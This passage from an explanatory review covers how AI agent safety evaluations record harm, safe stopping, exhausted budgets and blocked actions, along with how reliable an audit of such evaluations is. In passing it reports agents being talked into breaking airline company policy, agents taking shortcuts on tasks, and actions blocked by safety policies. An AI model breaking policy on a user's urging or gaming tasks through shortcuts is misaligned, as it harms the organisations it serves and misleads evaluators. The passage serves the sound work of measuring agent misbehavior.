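This result is mildly reassuring, but it concerns success rather than misbehavior, and the main comparison used one open model with a limit that allowed about two attempts. Agents may also be bad at tracking tokens. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between agents' capability and their awareness of their remaining budget. A limit of 20 steps is easier to count down, so disclosing it could have a larger effect. Until someone measures how disclosure affects misbehavior, evaluators should state whether the agent knew its budget and avoid applying the results to a different budget.

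### How reliable the audit is

Bouke is the audit's only author and derived its questions from the competing-hazards model. An evaluation could therefore serve its purpose well and still fail the audit. For example, if a benchmark runs every agent until it reaches a natural ending or a shared budget, researchers can estimate the probability of harm within that budget from the share of harmful runs. They need step-by-step logs only to explain that share or to estimate a hazard.

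To check the answers, a second extractor repeated the key questions for all 22 incidents and for 30 evaluations without seeing the first set of answers. Bouke reports the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two extractions agreed in 87% of cases on whether an evaluation recorded safe stopping (κ = 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed in only 73% to 77% of cases on whether it separated blocked attempts, separated exhausted budgets or released logs (κ between 0.31 and 0.47). For incidents, they agreed in 55% of cases on whether the task was feasible (κ = 0.33), mostly because one extraction gave an inferred answer where the other had "unknown".

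Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations, including all those that seemed to release logs, against the original sources. The final answers differed from the first extraction in 108 of 550 decisions, or 20%. Bouke did not recheck the other 52, so their answers probably contain more errors.

Bouke also tested the main counts by resolving every partial or undetermined answer one way and then the other, and the counts held up. Under the most generous reading, 44 evaluations treated safe stopping as an outcome, still fewer than half. Between 19 and 27 recorded safe stopping and harm as separate outcomes. These ranges account for ambiguous answers but not for mistaken ones.

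Two of the headline figures also depend on how Bouke counted evaluations that didn't mention something. The 79 evaluations classed as merging exhausted budgets with failure include any that didn't mention the distinction. At least 28 of them would have to be misclassified before they stopped being a majority of the 102. Bouke read the primary source in full for only 67 evaluations, so some of the 90 that appear not to mention disclosure may do so on unread pages. Even if all 35 of the others mentioned it, 55 would not.

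The finding that no evaluation recorded everything is less certain. It covers only the 26 evaluations whose step-by-step logs are known to have been released. Bouke could not determine whether the evaluators had released logs for another 43, and one of those could be an exception.

### What better logs cost, and what old ones can reveal

The record would be tiny compared with the transcripts, since a thousand runs of 100 steps would produce only 100,000 short rows. Deciding what to put in the rows takes more work than storing them. To find out which tasks remained feasible under their strictest policy, Davidovich and colleagues reran the existing solutions to 89 tasks. Those solutions still worked for 50 tasks. The researchers wrote new solutions for another 32 and judged the remaining seven impossible.

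Labeling harmful attempts is also expensive, because someone has to read the transcripts. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that having a leading model read million-token transcripts several times can be too expensive, and that the money might be better spent on more runs. But they argue that spotting a specific behavior is much easier than performing a long task, and that reading a few logs closely often reveals more than extra runs would. They also recommend checking the model's labels against human ones. This matters especially for rare harms, where even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

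In their own case study, they reanalyzed old transcripts from a simulated airline help desk. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores for completing tasks reliably, but the transcripts showed that customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy. They also found that half of the 50 tasks were faulty. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar reanalysis, in which automated reading of logs, with manual checks on a sample, uncovered shortcuts by agents and a serious bug in the software around them.

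An evaluator with complete transcripts can usually recover the number of steps, how each run ended, any attempts to stop and any blocked actions that returned an error. The original prompt may also show whether the agent knew its budget. But no analysis can recover what a censored run would have done next, or an action that the software blocked without logging. Even a study designed to record blocks can lose data. Davidovich and colleagues ran 3,204 trials under their strictest policy but had complete evidence of blocked actions for only 2,051. If longer runs were more likely to have incomplete logs, the share of all trials with a block could be higher than the 33% they observed.

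Developers may have good reasons not to publish transcripts, which can contain private data, trade secrets or test answers that future models might learn. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. If transcripts aren't published, Bouke proposes that developers at a minimum publish the number of each type of event at every step, as in the second table for the invented log. A reader can calculate the hazards and the cumulative incidence from those counts. But the counts don't show which runs share a task, so the reader can't calculate a trustworthy interval or tell whether a falling hazard comes from the riskier tasks dropping out. Publishing the counts separately for each task would solve much of this problem without revealing what any agent wrote.
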